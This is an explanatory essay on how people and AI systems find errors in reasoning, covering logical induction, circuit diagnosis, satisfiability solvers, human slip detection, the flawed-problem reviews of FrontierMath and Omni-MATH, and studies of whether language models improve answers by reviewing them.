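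Working out which check is most worthwhile also takes computation, which creates a regress. I. J. Good used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that solve this problem optimally before they act. Real systems have to rely on approximations, which can lead them to overlook the belief that is wrong.

### Prices for unproved statements

A system that cannot check most of its beliefs can still hold them with more or less sensible degrees of confidence. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a standard for this based on an analogy with a stock market. Each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share, so a reasoner that is 77% sure that 2,047 is prime sets the price at 77 cents.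 The reasoner revises its prices every day, while a separate "deductive process" gradually proves more statements.

The traders in this market are programs that try to profit from errors in the prices. Suppose the reasoner prices a share in "this digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for each digit far beyond those it has worked out. About one in ten of the digits computed so far is a 7, so a trader that sells one share per digit takes in 15 cents and pays out 10 cents on average. After 1,000 digits it has made about $50, and if the reasoner never changes its price, the profit will grow without limit.

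A trader can also profit from an inconsistency without knowing which belief is wrong. If a statement costs 60 cents and its negation costs 55 cents, the trader sells one share of each for $1.15. Exactly one of the two is true, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 15 cents. The trade counts as a profit even if nobody ever proves either statement. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that bets in this theory are judged by whether they pay in "propositionally consistent worlds", which are ways of assigning true and false to statements that respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Unprovable statements can have prices too, and the prices of a statement and its negation should add up to $1.

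A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that meets this standard. Roughly, the algorithm simulates a growing list of traders and sets each day's prices so that together they can gain almost nothing.

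This one condition implies that a logical inductor learns to predict patterns among statements, often long before it could work out the statements themselves. For instance, if a slow program prints 1 on every even-numbered run, the reasoner will eventually assign a high probability to a 1 for even-numbered runs that nobody has yet had time to complete. When statements look random, as with the digits of π, it learns to use their overall frequency. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, but this does not prove that its reasoning is sound.

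However, the guarantee gives no useful bound on how long a particular error will last. If you replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days with nonsense, traders could make a great deal of money in that time, but only a finite amount, so the altered reasoner would still meet the condition.

The reasoning may still take an impractical amount of computation. The limit on running time applies to the traders, while the reasoner only has to be computable, so a program would eventually produce each price. Each "day" lasts as long as the algorithm needs to finish the next set of prices, and the algorithm must account for more traders as the days pass. Faster hardware would shorten each day, but nobody could use the guarantee to work out how many days a given mistake would last.

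## How does a surprising result lead a system to the faulty step?

A system that can't check all its beliefs can still look for errors when it encounters an anomaly, which is a result that conflicts with what it expected or already believes. The anomaly gives the system a reason to search and a place to start.

Suppose a clinic's stock-control program records a delivery of 200 vaccine doses on Monday and 140 injections during the week, so it predicts that 60 doses will be left on Friday. A nurse counts 48. The program detects the mismatch and lists the assumptions behind its prediction, any of which could be wrong: the delivery contained 200 doses, the nurses recorded every injection, nobody threw any doses away, and Friday's count is correct. The easiest test is a recount, which gives 48 again. The program then requests the delivery note, which lists only 188 doses. It replaces 200 with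 188, and the prediction becomes 48. Finally, it rechecks everything else that relied on the figure of 200, such as the date of the next order and the payment to the supplier.

Most of these steps need only arithmetic and good records. The difficulty lies in getting from the mismatch to the assumption that caused it.

### Why a failed prediction doesn't identify the false assumption

A failed prediction, like the conflicting sums in the 222 + 222 = 555 example, shows that something is wrong but not what. The clinic's four assumptions could be wrong in 15 combinations.

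The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all beliefs. One of Duhem's examples was a dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and an experiment by Léon Foucault indicated the opposite. Duhem argued that the experiment refuted only the whole set of assumptions behind the prediction, which included claims about how water acts on the particles. A determined supporter could have changed those claims and kept the particle theory.

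The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares two cases from astronomy. When Uranus didn't follow the orbit Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, so astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. But Vulcan doesn't exist, and the anomaly remained until Einstein's general relativity explained it.

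Quine thought that people usually respond to an anomaly by making the fewest changes they can to their least central beliefs. In both cases, that meant proposing a new planet and keeping Newton's theory. This sensible habit led people to the false assumption in only one of the two cases.

Some writers have concluded from cases like these that something other than evidence, such as scientists' political or career interests, must settle which belief to give up. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that although it may always be logically possible to keep a favourite belief, that doesn't make it reasonable. After a single anomaly, any of several beliefs could be wrong, but a reasoner can often test them separately. Astronomers, for example, could test whether Neptune existed by pointing a telescope at the place where it was supposed to be.

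### Finding the broken part of a circuit

Computer scientists have a systematic way to narrow down the possible faults, called model-based diagnosis. A diagnostic program uses a description of how a device should work to predict its behavior, compares the predictions with measurements, and calculates which parts could be broken. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes one such program, the General Diagnostic Engine. In that paper, the "parts" that can fail include steps in a logical inference, so the method also applies to reasoning. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gives a mathematical theory of the same process.

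Both papers use a circuit with three multipliers and two adders:

| Part | What it should compute | Expected output | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3 × 2 | 6 | not measured |
| M2 | 2 × 3 | 6 | not measured |
| M3 | 2 × 3 | 6 | not measured |
| A1 | M1's output + M2's output | 12 | 10 |
| A2 | M2's output + M3's output | 12 | 12 |

The prediction that A1 will read 12 depends on M1, M2 and A1 all working. It reads 10, so at least one of them is broken. De Kleer and Williams call a set of parts that can't all be working a conflict:

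{M1, M2, A1}

A2's reading also provides information, even though it is the expected one. If M1 and A1 both work, then M2 must be producing 10 − 6 = 4. If M3 and A2 also work, A2 should read 4 + 6 = 10. It reads 12, so there is another conflict:

{M1, M3, A1, A2}

An explanation has to include at least one part from each conflict. M1 and A1 each appear in both conflicts, so a fault in either one is enough by itself. M2 is only in the first conflict, so it has to be combined with a part from the second. Adding M1 or A1 would make M2 unnecessary, which leaves M3 and A2. The minimal explanations, those with no unnecessary parts, are therefore {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}.

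| Broken parts | How they would produce 10 and 12 | M1's output |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | M1 gives 4, and 4 + 6 = 10 | 4 |
| A1 | A1 receives 6 and 6 but gives 10 | 6 |
| M2 and M3 | M2 gives 4 and M3 gives 8, so 6 + 4 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12 | 6 |
| M2 and A2 | M2 gives 4, so 6 + 4 = 10, and A2 receives 4 and 6 but gives 12 | 6 |

Each of the five parts can be working or broken, which gives 32 combinations. The two readings rule out only five of these, because the method allows for extra broken parts that happen to give the right output. The remaining 27 combinations each contain at least one of the four minimal explanations, so the program can track just those four.

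De Kleer and Williams recommend measuring M1's output next, because this separates the two explanations with only one broken part, M1 or A1. If each part has an independent 1% chance of being broken, each of these explanations starts out 99 times as likely as either pair. The pairs also require a coincidence in which two errors offset each other so that A2 outputs exactly 12.

If M1's output is 4, then M1 is broken, and that fault alone explains the result. If it is 6, the explanation {M1} is ruled out, leaving the other three. Measuring M2's output is then a good next step. If that is also 6, A1 is adding 6 and 6 and getting 10, so A1 is broken. If it is 4, the fault is in one of the pairs, and measuring M3's output will show which.

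However, a measurement can also rule out every explanation on the list and require new ones. Reiter gives the example of measuring M2's output first and getting 5, which none of the four explanations allows. M2 must then be broken, along with either M1 or A1 and either M3 or A2. This gives four new explanations, each with three broken parts. Ruling out explanations one by one is therefore not safe for multiple faults, but Reiter proves that it is safe for single faults if each explanation predicts whether the measurement will give a particular result.

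The General Diagnostic Engine chooses the measurement expected to leave the least uncertainty. It looks only one measurement ahead, because planning a whole sequence would take too much computation. In a 1,000-step calculation with one wrong step, a good strategy is to check the result halfway through, then halfway through whichever half contains the error, and so on. Ten checks are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This works only if the error affects every later result and the system can reliably judge intermediate results.

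### Keeping a record of reasons

To list the assumptions behind a result, a system needs a record of how it reached that result. A truth maintenance system keeps such a record. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a version that attaches a justification to each belief, naming the other beliefs that support it. A justification can also depend on the absence of a belief. For example, a system might believe that a clinic is open on Friday because it has no record of a closure.

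These records solve a problem from the earlier frozen peas example, in which a reasoner dropped its observation that the peas were not frozen and concluded again that they were. With a truth maintenance system, the reasoner could trace that conclusion back through "the air inside is below zero" to "the freezer is on", and so know which beliefs to test. If it found that the freezer was off, it could withdraw the other two beliefs and any that depended on them, such as a belief that the ice cream was still solid.

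A belief can also have several independent justifications. In the circuit, M2's output should be 6 if M2 works. It should also be 6 if A2 and M3 work, whether or not M2 does, because A2 reads 12 and M3 should be contributing 6. The General Diagnostic Engine stores both sets of assumptions, so it can withdraw one justification without losing the other.

Good records also save time when a system has to undo a choice. A planning program might make ten yes-or-no choices and then discover that the second and fifth are incompatible. If it always undoes its latest choice first, it could try all 32 combinations of the last five choices before it reconsiders the fifth. Doyle's method, called dependency-directed backtracking, uses the justifications to go straight to the choices responsible. It also stores a summary of why they failed so that the program won't repeat the combination.

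### How solvers learn from contradictions

Modern satisfiability solvers use the same idea. These programs look for a way to mark each statement in a list true or false so that a set of rules is satisfied, or prove that there isn't one. Engineers use them to check chip designs, among other things. Most of the best ones use a method called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL).

Take a work rota with two rules:

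- If Ann and Dee both work on Monday, Cal must work then too, to supervise them.
- Ann, Cal and Dee can't all work on Monday, because there are only two desks.

A solver might begin by putting Ann on Monday, Ben on Tuesday and Eve on Wednesday. It then puts Dee on Monday. The supervision rule now requires Cal to work on Monday, but the desk rule forbids it. The solver traces this contradiction back and finds that only the choices about Ann and Dee contributed to it. It adds the rule "Ann and Dee can't both work on Monday" and returns to the point just after it chose Ann's day. The new rule immediately keeps Dee off Monday.

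The new rule also applies to the rest of the search. If the full rota has 20 yes-or-no choices, there are 1,048,576 possible rotas, and this rule excludes a quarter of them. *A Deep Dive into Conflict Generating Decisions* (2021) uses the number of conflicts per decision as one measure of how a solver is working, because each conflict can yield a rule that reduces the remaining search.

Solvers don't keep every rule they learn. When researchers made Kissat, a leading solver, keep all of them, it performed worse on every type of problem they tried. When they made it periodically delete them all, it remained nearly as good as the best solvers at problems that had a solution, but became much worse at proving that a problem had none.

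A solver can go through this cycle very quickly because it has an exact test for contradiction. Detecting that Cal must both work and not work on Monday takes very little computation, never produces a false alarm, and requires no judgment about whether the rota looks plausible. Each learned rule follows logically from the original ones, so it can't exclude a correct solution.

With a less reliable test, the system could learn mistaken rules. If 1% of its rules were mistaken, and the mistakes were independent, there would be a 63% chance of at least one bad rule among the first 100. A faster system would reach its hundredth rule, and probably its first bad one, sooner. The bad rule might then exclude the right answer for the rest of the search.

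Reiter's method needs a way to test whether a set of statements is consistent. He points out that no procedure can do this for every set of statements in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Such tests do exist for many practical problems, including ordinary digital circuits, but they apply only to the rules that somebody has written down. If the rules leave out that Ann is on holiday, the solver may produce a rota that satisfies every rule and still doesn't work.

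### Noticing that something is going wrong

Outside problems like these, a system usually has to decide whether a disappointing result is evidence of an error or just bad luck. Anderson and Perlis, two of the researchers behind active logic, proposed a routine for doing this called the metacognitive loop. (Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking.) The loop has three stages:

1. Note: the system compares what happens with what it expected and registers any anomaly.
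2. Assess: it judges how serious the anomaly is and what probably caused it.
3. Guide: it chooses a response and carries it out. It might collect more data, ask for help, retrain part of itself, or ignore the problem.

In one of their group's experiments, a program learned by trial and error to collect rewards on a grid of squares. The researchers then changed the rewards. A standard learning program had to unlearn its old behavior gradually, because it kept going back to squares that used to give high rewards. Programs with the loop compared the rewards they received with the rewards they expected. When the rewards fell too far short, a program could explore more, or discard what it had learned and start again. These programs generally recovered better, especially after large changes.

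By starting again, the program can correct its errors without identifying which of its learned values are wrong, but it also discards the ones that are still right. This is worthwhile when most of the values are wrong and relearning is quick, though it would be wasteful for a system that had spent months learning and had a single mistaken belief.

The system also has to choose how many disappointing results to tolerate before starting again. If 10% of results are disappointing when nothing is wrong, a program that starts again after two disappointing results in a row will do so needlessly about once every 110 results. Waiting for three in a row reduces needless restarts to about one every 1,110 results, but the program then takes longer to react to a real change.

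Language models may lack the habits needed to run such a loop well. One researcher argued online in 2026 that people have many metacognitive skills they barely notice, such as pausing to check their progress on a problem or considering how important a conclusion is before accepting it. Much of each skill is remembering to use it at the right moment. Written text contains many examples of reasoning but fewer of people managing their reasoning, and people rarely describe habits that have become automatic. Models trained to predict text would therefore have fewer examples from which to learn these skills.

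The main evidence comes from *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta et al., 2025), which compares recordings of people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. The people spent more time thinking about their own thinking. The models often rechecked claims they had already verified, which takes time without making them more likely to find an error elsewhere. They also tended to use a narrower range of strategies on loosely defined problems, where a wider range would have helped.

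The researcher concluded that the models could already check their work in useful ways but often didn't do so at the right time. That would help explain why reminders had mixed results. When Kargupta and colleagues prompted models to use the kinds of thinking that had worked best on a type of problem, performance sometimes improved substantially, but it got worse almost as often.

This evidence isn't conclusive. People asked to think aloud may describe their thinking differently from a model trying to reach an answer. The tested models also included open ones, such as DeepSeek-R1, that were well behind the best systems by late 2026. The researcher admitted that part of the case rested on personal impressions, and expected developers to narrow or close the gap fairly soon. A model also might not need human-like habits. If its thinking is fast enough and uses little enough computing power,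 it could work through an explicit checklist each time, where a person would rely on a feeling that something was off.

### Errors that cause no surprise

Even a system that checks its work carefully won't search for an error that never produces an anomaly. A faulty multiplier that adds its inputs still gives the right answer for 2 × 2. De Kleer and Williams's method allows for this possibility that a broken part can work normally on some inputs and fail on others.

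Errors can also cancel out. In the circuit, suppose M1 gives 8, M2 gives 4 and M3 gives 8. All three multipliers are broken, but both adders output 12, the correct value. In Reiter's theory, when all the observations fit the description of a working device, the only diagnosis is that nothing is broken, and a faster computer would just reach that diagnosis sooner.

An engineer could look for hidden faults by feeding different numbers into the circuit. A reasoner could likewise look for situations where its beliefs make risky predictions. But neither has an anomaly to guide the search, and a reasoner with many beliefs can test only some of them.

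Vague predictions make the problem worse. A program that predicts only that A1 will read between 5 and 20 would not investigate a reading of 10. It would raise fewer false alarms than a program that predicts exactly 12, but it would miss all four possible faults in the worked example.

### Surprises that lead to the wrong repair

A system can also notice an anomaly and attribute it to the wrong assumption. Suppose the clinic's program can't see any delivery notes. It estimates a 10% chance in any given week that a nurse forgets to record some injections, and a 1% chance that the supplier regularly sends too few doses. After one shortage, it should consider unrecorded injections about ten times as likely a cause as the supplier. If the supplier is in fact responsible, the program will probably change the injection records, which were right, and leave the incorrect delivery figure unchanged.

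More shortages could reveal the mistake. The chance of separate lapses by nurses in three consecutive weeks is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, while the initial chance that the supplier regularly sends too few doses was 1%. After three shortages, the supplier is about ten times as likely to be responsible. But the program will detect this only if it considers the three weeks together. If it explains each shortage separately and never revisits the explanation, it can make the same wrong repair every week.

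Even considering the weeks together may not be enough to find the faulty step. A nurse who regularly forgets to record injections would explain the pattern as well as a supplier who regularly sends too few doses. Further shortages wouldn't show which explanation is right, however quickly the program analysed them, so somebody would have to open a box and count the doses.

Sometimes the real cause isn't one of the possibilities the system considers. Reiter says his theory needs a list, fixed in advance, of the parts that might fail. If a stray drop of solder connects two wires that should be separate, every part on the list may be working. The program will still look for an explanation among those parts, and it may find one that fits.

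De Kleer and Williams point out that troubleshooting starts from the assumption that the description of a device is right and the device itself is faulty. Scientists assume the reverse, so when the two don't match, they change the description. A system that starts from the wrong assumption can reason correctly at every later step and still repair the wrong thing. For example, an engineer with an incorrect circuit diagram could replace component A1 several times and still get the unexpected reading of 10.

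## How quickly do people find errors, and how does AI compare?

People can take from a fraction of a second to more than two decades to find a mistake, depending largely on what they can compare it with. Someone who presses the wrong key usually knows which key was right, but someone reading a flawed proof may have no way to check it except to read it again.

### Slips

Psychologists study slips by asking volunteers to sort pictures as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys, while electrodes on the scalp record their brain activity. After a wrong press, the voltage over the front and middle of the head briefly drops, which researchers call the error-related negativity. Gehring, Goss and colleagues (1993), in *A Neural Mechanism System for Error Detection and Compensation*, found that this drop was stronger when people were trying to be accurate than when they were putting speed first.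 They also linked it to people's attempts to make up for the mistake.

In *An Action-Independent Role for Midfrontal Theta Activity Prior to Error Commission* (2022), the drop came on average 42 milliseconds after a wrong key press and 59 milliseconds after a wrong eye movement. In other experiments, it mostly peaked between 50 and 150 milliseconds. It can begin before the wrong response is visible, which intrigued the first researchers to study it, according to Holroyd et al. (2004). One explanation is that the brain keeps processing the picture after sending the wrong command, so the right command soon arrives and conflicts with the wrong one.

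But the brain can respond to an error that the person doesn't notice. In 2001, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found that the drop was about as strong after wrong eye movements that people didn't notice as after ones they did. A later wave, which peaks roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds after the error, better indicated whether they had noticed. Even so, people often detect this kind of slip in under half a second.

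A computer could easily beat that. A 2-gigahertz processor goes through 84 million cycles in 42 milliseconds, far more than it needs to compare a key press with the right one. But in this task, unlike in most reasoning, the checker can get the right answer with almost no work.

### Calculations and spreadsheets

In *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving* (1984), the psychologist Carl Martin Allwood asked students to think aloud while they solved statistics problems. The students caught most of their calculation slips but fewer of their mistakes in choosing a method. They rarely noticed a step they had left out, because an omission leaves no wrong line on the page to look at.

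Allwood also recorded what led students to notice an error. Sometimes they were making a routine check, sometimes they recognised a particular mistake straight away, and sometimes they had a vague feeling that something was off and looked for the cause. The last case resembles a diagnostic program searching for the cause of an anomaly, except that the student may not be able to say what the anomaly was.

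Raymond Panko, a researcher at the University of Hawaii, measured how well people find errors in somebody else's work. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), he gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. The students knew they were looking for errors, and working alone they found 63% of them. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three and found 83%, mostly by pooling what each member had already found.

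If each student had found each error with an independent probability of 63%, three students would have found

1 − 0.37³ ≈ 95%

of the errors between them. The groups fell short of this, probably because some errors were harder for everyone. For example, if students found half of the errors 95% of the time and the other half only 31% of the time, the average would still be 63%, but three students would find about 84%. As with copies of an AI that all run the same test, extra reviewers help less when they tend to miss the same things.

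Panko's rate may also overstate how well people check their own spreadsheets, since people tend to be less critical of their own arguments than of other people's.

### Mistakes that experts missed

In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour. Mathematicians accepted his proof of this four-colour theorem until 1890, when Percy Heawood showed that it had a gap.

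Kempe's method was to colour a map one country at a time, recolouring earlier countries when necessary. Suppose one country is still blank and its neighbours already use all four colours. Kempe would start from a red neighbour, say, and find all the red and green countries connected to it through other red and green countries. Swapping red and green throughout this chain never gives two neighbouring countries the same colour. If the chain doesn't include the blank country's green neighbour, the swap frees red for the blank country.

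This works when the blank country has four neighbours. With five, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. Each was safe by itself, but the first could change the chain that the second relied on. Heawood drew a map of 25 countries on which making both swaps gave two neighbouring countries the same colour. He had detected and located the error but couldn't correct it, and could only use Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough.

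The mistake may have lasted eleven years partly because the theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer. No map needs five colours, so readers had no counterexample to prompt them to look for a mistake in Kempe's argument and could find it only by checking the steps.

In his essay *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky recalled that several groups of mathematicians had studied his 1992–93 paper in seminars and used it in their own work. None of them noticed that a key lemma, an intermediate result that the main proof relied on, was wrong. Voevodsky found the mistake himself while lecturing on the paper in 1999–2000. He couldn't save the lemma as stated, but he proved a weaker one that was enough for the applications.

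The other mistake lasted longer. Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a result in 1989, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that it couldn't be true. But Simpson hadn't found the faulty step in their proof, so the mistake could have been in his argument. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky went on believing the result until the autumn of 2013, 15 years after Simpson's argument and 24 years after publication.

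Voevodsky thought that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it looks like arguments they know to be correct. If so, nobody was checking the relevant step for most of the 24 years, which makes them a poor measure of how fast people think. He responded by working on foundations of mathematics that would let computers check proofs like his.

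The Kempe and Voevodsky cases are also unusual. Well-known cases like these leave out mistakes that nobody has found yet and most of those that referees catch quickly. These cases show that expert errors can last for decades, but not how long they typically last.

Much of the time an ordinary review takes is spent waiting. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that peer review of a typical maths proof takes half a year or more. Graders for First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research-level problems, met at Harvard and finished in two days. Two or three referees reviewed each of ten questions, depending on how intricate it was, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The graders cut the usual time by a factor of about 90 by meeting and starting work right away. An always-available AI would have the same advantage even if it read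 no faster than they did.

### What AI found in FrontierMath

In First Proof, people looked for mistakes in AI systems' answers. Most of the evidence that AI is good at finding errors comes from the reverse, where an AI reads something people wrote and people then decide whether its objections are right.

A large example involves FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished maths problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a program marks each answer as right or wrong. The first version had 350 problems: 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in the hardest group, Tier 4. Epoch's figures for the number of faulty problems changed a great deal over time:

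| When | Share of problems | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | 7% | Epoch's estimate of problems with errors |
| October 2025 | 2% | Problems with known errors that Epoch hadn't yet corrected |
| 11 May 2026 | About a third | Problems that an AI-assisted review had flagged as having fatal errors |
| 12 June 2026 | 42% | Problems whose errors Epoch addressed in a new version |

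The first two figures come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). The May figure comes from a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, in which Epoch said it believed most of the flags were valid and would release new scores after a thorough human review. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 5 and 7, respectively. These 147 problems are 42% of the original 350, about six times the original estimate.

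Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* dates the original problem sets to 28 February 2025 for Tiers 1–3 and 1 July 2025 for Tier 4, so their errors lasted up to about fifteen and eleven months before the new version appeared. Epoch collected errors as it came across them, and the AI-assisted review may have been the first systematic search since the original vetting, so these periods don't measure how long people spent searching.

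Epoch's announcements don't identify the AI system or explain how it looked for errors. They also don't say how many flags people confirmed, and the published totals aren't enough to calculate it. A third of 350 is about 117, 30 fewer than the 147 problems that Epoch changed. The review was still under way in May, so it may have raised more flags later, and people may have found some errors themselves. If there were no later flags, the AI-assisted review caught at most about 80% of the errors that Epoch eventually addressed. The false alarm rate is also unknown, although Epoch's belief that most flags were valid suggests that it was below half.

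The announcements also omit how long the AI's part took, but the human part was probably slower. The new version came out 32 days after the May notice. Epoch says a typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. If confirming a flag took four hours on average, 117 flags would take 468 hours, or nearly twelve working weeks for one person. A faster AI would produce the list sooner, but confirming the flags would take just as long unless the AI also made its objections easier to confirm.

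Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical, and reports that correcting them raised scores across the board but left the ranking of the models much the same. In January 2026, Epoch had found a similar fault on a smaller scale, in the program that marked one Tier 4 problem. Five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved that problem but received no credit.

Another case shows how models' answers could have revealed the errors. Epoch had misstated one of its public example problems, and several models had correctly solved the problem as written, all answering 281,718,171,540. Models are very unlikely to agree on a twelve-digit number by chance. Either they had all solved the problem correctly or they had all made the same mistake, and both possibilities would have justified rechecking the official answer.

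But when a model gives the "wrong" answer to a very hard problem, the most plausible explanation is that the problem was too hard for it. In October 2025, Epoch reported that no model had solved 43% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 on any run. It allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems and concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. Eight months later, it corrected or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. The match between the two figures may be a coincidence, and Epoch hasn't said how far the two groups overlap. Still, faults in the test caused some of the failures that had looked like limits of the models.

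### What a weak judge costs

Epoch had people check the AI's objections. In many other settings, one AI system judges another without human review, and the judge may be the weaker system.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, studied this with Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level maths problems. A mathematician checked every problem twice, filling in missing information and tagging those that an automatic judge couldn't mark, such as requests for a proof. Removing the tagged problems left 4,181, which the researchers call Omni-MATH-2-Filtered. Five models answered these problems, and two AI judges, Omni-Judge (which came with the original problem set) and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, compared each answer with the official one.

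The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, or roughly 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them, excluding cases where the problem or official answer was faulty. Because the sample contains only disagreements, it leaves out any cases where both judges made the same mistake, and the 96.4% is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate.

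Omni-Judge mostly failed to see that two different expressions were equal. In one problem, the official answer was a sum: for each i from 1 to n, take the smaller of n + 1 − i and 2i − 1, and add up the results. GPT-5 gave a shorter formula, n(n + 1)/3 rounded up to a whole number. For n = 4, the sum is

1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7,

and the formula gives 20/3, which rounds up to 7. The two are equal for every n, but Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because the formula involved rounding and the official answer didn't. In the terms used here, that's a false alarm. Trying a few values of n wouldn't have proved that the answers were equal, but it would have given the judge a good reason to doubt its objection.

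These false alarms affected some models more than others. Gemini 3 Pro's score from Omni-Judge was 3.3 percentage points lower than its score from GPT-5 mini on the easiest group of problems, and 12 points lower on the hardest. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of the five models when GPT-5 mini was the judge, but not when the weaker Omni-Judge was.

A judge that was good enough for an earlier generation of models can become useless for a later one without getting any worse. Imagine a judge that rejects every wrong answer but also rejects 5% of right ones, and give it 1,000 answers from each of three models:

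| Model's true accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | False alarms as a share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 35 | 10% |
| 90% | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 98% | 20 | 49 | 71% |

When the judge checks the weakest model's answers, nine out of ten rejections point to a real error. When it checks the strongest model's answers, most rejections are the judge's mistakes, and a person following them up would spend most of the time defending right answers. An AI that used such a judge to check its own work would have the same problem if its reasoning improved but its checking did not.

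A better judge can still be wrong if the problems or official answers it relies on are faulty. In 14 of the 100 disagreements, the mathematicians found a fault in the problem set. Eleven were wrong or incomplete official answers, which the earlier clean-up hadn't looked for. The other three were ambiguous problem statements. The clean-up had looked for these, but two careful readings missed them because the ambiguity became clear only when someone tried to solve the problem.

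One of the eleven asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The official answer listed four pairs: (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85, which is 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave a general description covering all the pairs, and Omni-Judge accepted it. GPT-5 mini, the more capable judge, marked it wrong because it more faithfully followed its instructions to treat the official answer as correct.

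Both judges also failed on problems that no one could answer as written. One geometry problem asked for the perimeter of a figure that was missing. GPT-5 pointed this out and asked for the figure, but Omni-Judge marked the reply as incorrect because it didn't contain the official answer, 23.

### Giving people and AI the same errors

A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same mix of flawed and sound work, and record each group's errors found, false alarms and time. The FrontierMath review doesn't allow this comparison, because no group of people searched the same problems under the same conditions. Omni-MATH-2 compares one AI judge with another and uses people to settle their disagreements.

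*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five sets of questions with long solutions, covering medicine, maths, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar. Experts confirmed that a solution was right or marked where it went wrong. For some of the flawed solutions, models introduced the errors, and people then reviewed and sometimes rewrote them. On some of the tasks, human experts did better than the best models tested.

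Those models date from March 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have since become much better at maths and coding, so the human lead may have shrunk or disappeared. The test's design is still useful, because the experts' annotations let researchers check whether a reviewer found the real flaw or rejected the solution because of a step that was correct.

AI can also help people find errors. Recchia and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The AI doesn't have to be right every time to help, since people can ignore a bad critique.

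These studies measure how well AI finds errors in work it is given, not how long it takes to detect its own errors, so they don't test the claim about fast self-correction. The key-press experiments do measure how quickly people detect their own errors, but only errors of the simplest kind.

Researchers could run a similar experiment with a reasoning model by marking the step where its written reasoning first went wrong and timing how long it took to retract that step. They would also have to count the errors it never retracted. Suppose a model made 100 errors and retracted 60 of them after two seconds each. The average over the retracted errors would be two seconds, which would make the model look far better than it was because it leaves out the other 40. The median over all 100 would also be two seconds, because more than half were retracted. If the model had retracted only 40, the average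 over retracted errors would still be two seconds, but the median over all 100 would be "never".

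## Do current AI models improve their answers when they review them?

Current models sometimes improve their answers by reviewing them. On logic puzzles whose answers are easy to check, review can remove most of a model's errors. On many other tasks, models change about as many right answers to wrong ones as they correct. Most of the tests below measure intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer without outside feedback.

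### What the early tests found

Huang and colleagues also reported larger drops in 2023 than the small one in GPT-3.5's maths score after review, described earlier. GPT-4, a stronger model, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two on a sample of the same school maths problems. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The wrong options in that test often look relevant to the question, so a request to reconsider may have led the model to switch to one of them.

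Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key, and Huang and colleagues found other problems too. In one writing test, the review prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did, and review raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the researchers put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before review and 75.1% after.

Review also gives a model extra attempts, which can raise its score even without review. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated maths problems, they scored 83.0% using nine responses per problem. Choosing the most common of nine independent answers gave a score of 88.2%.

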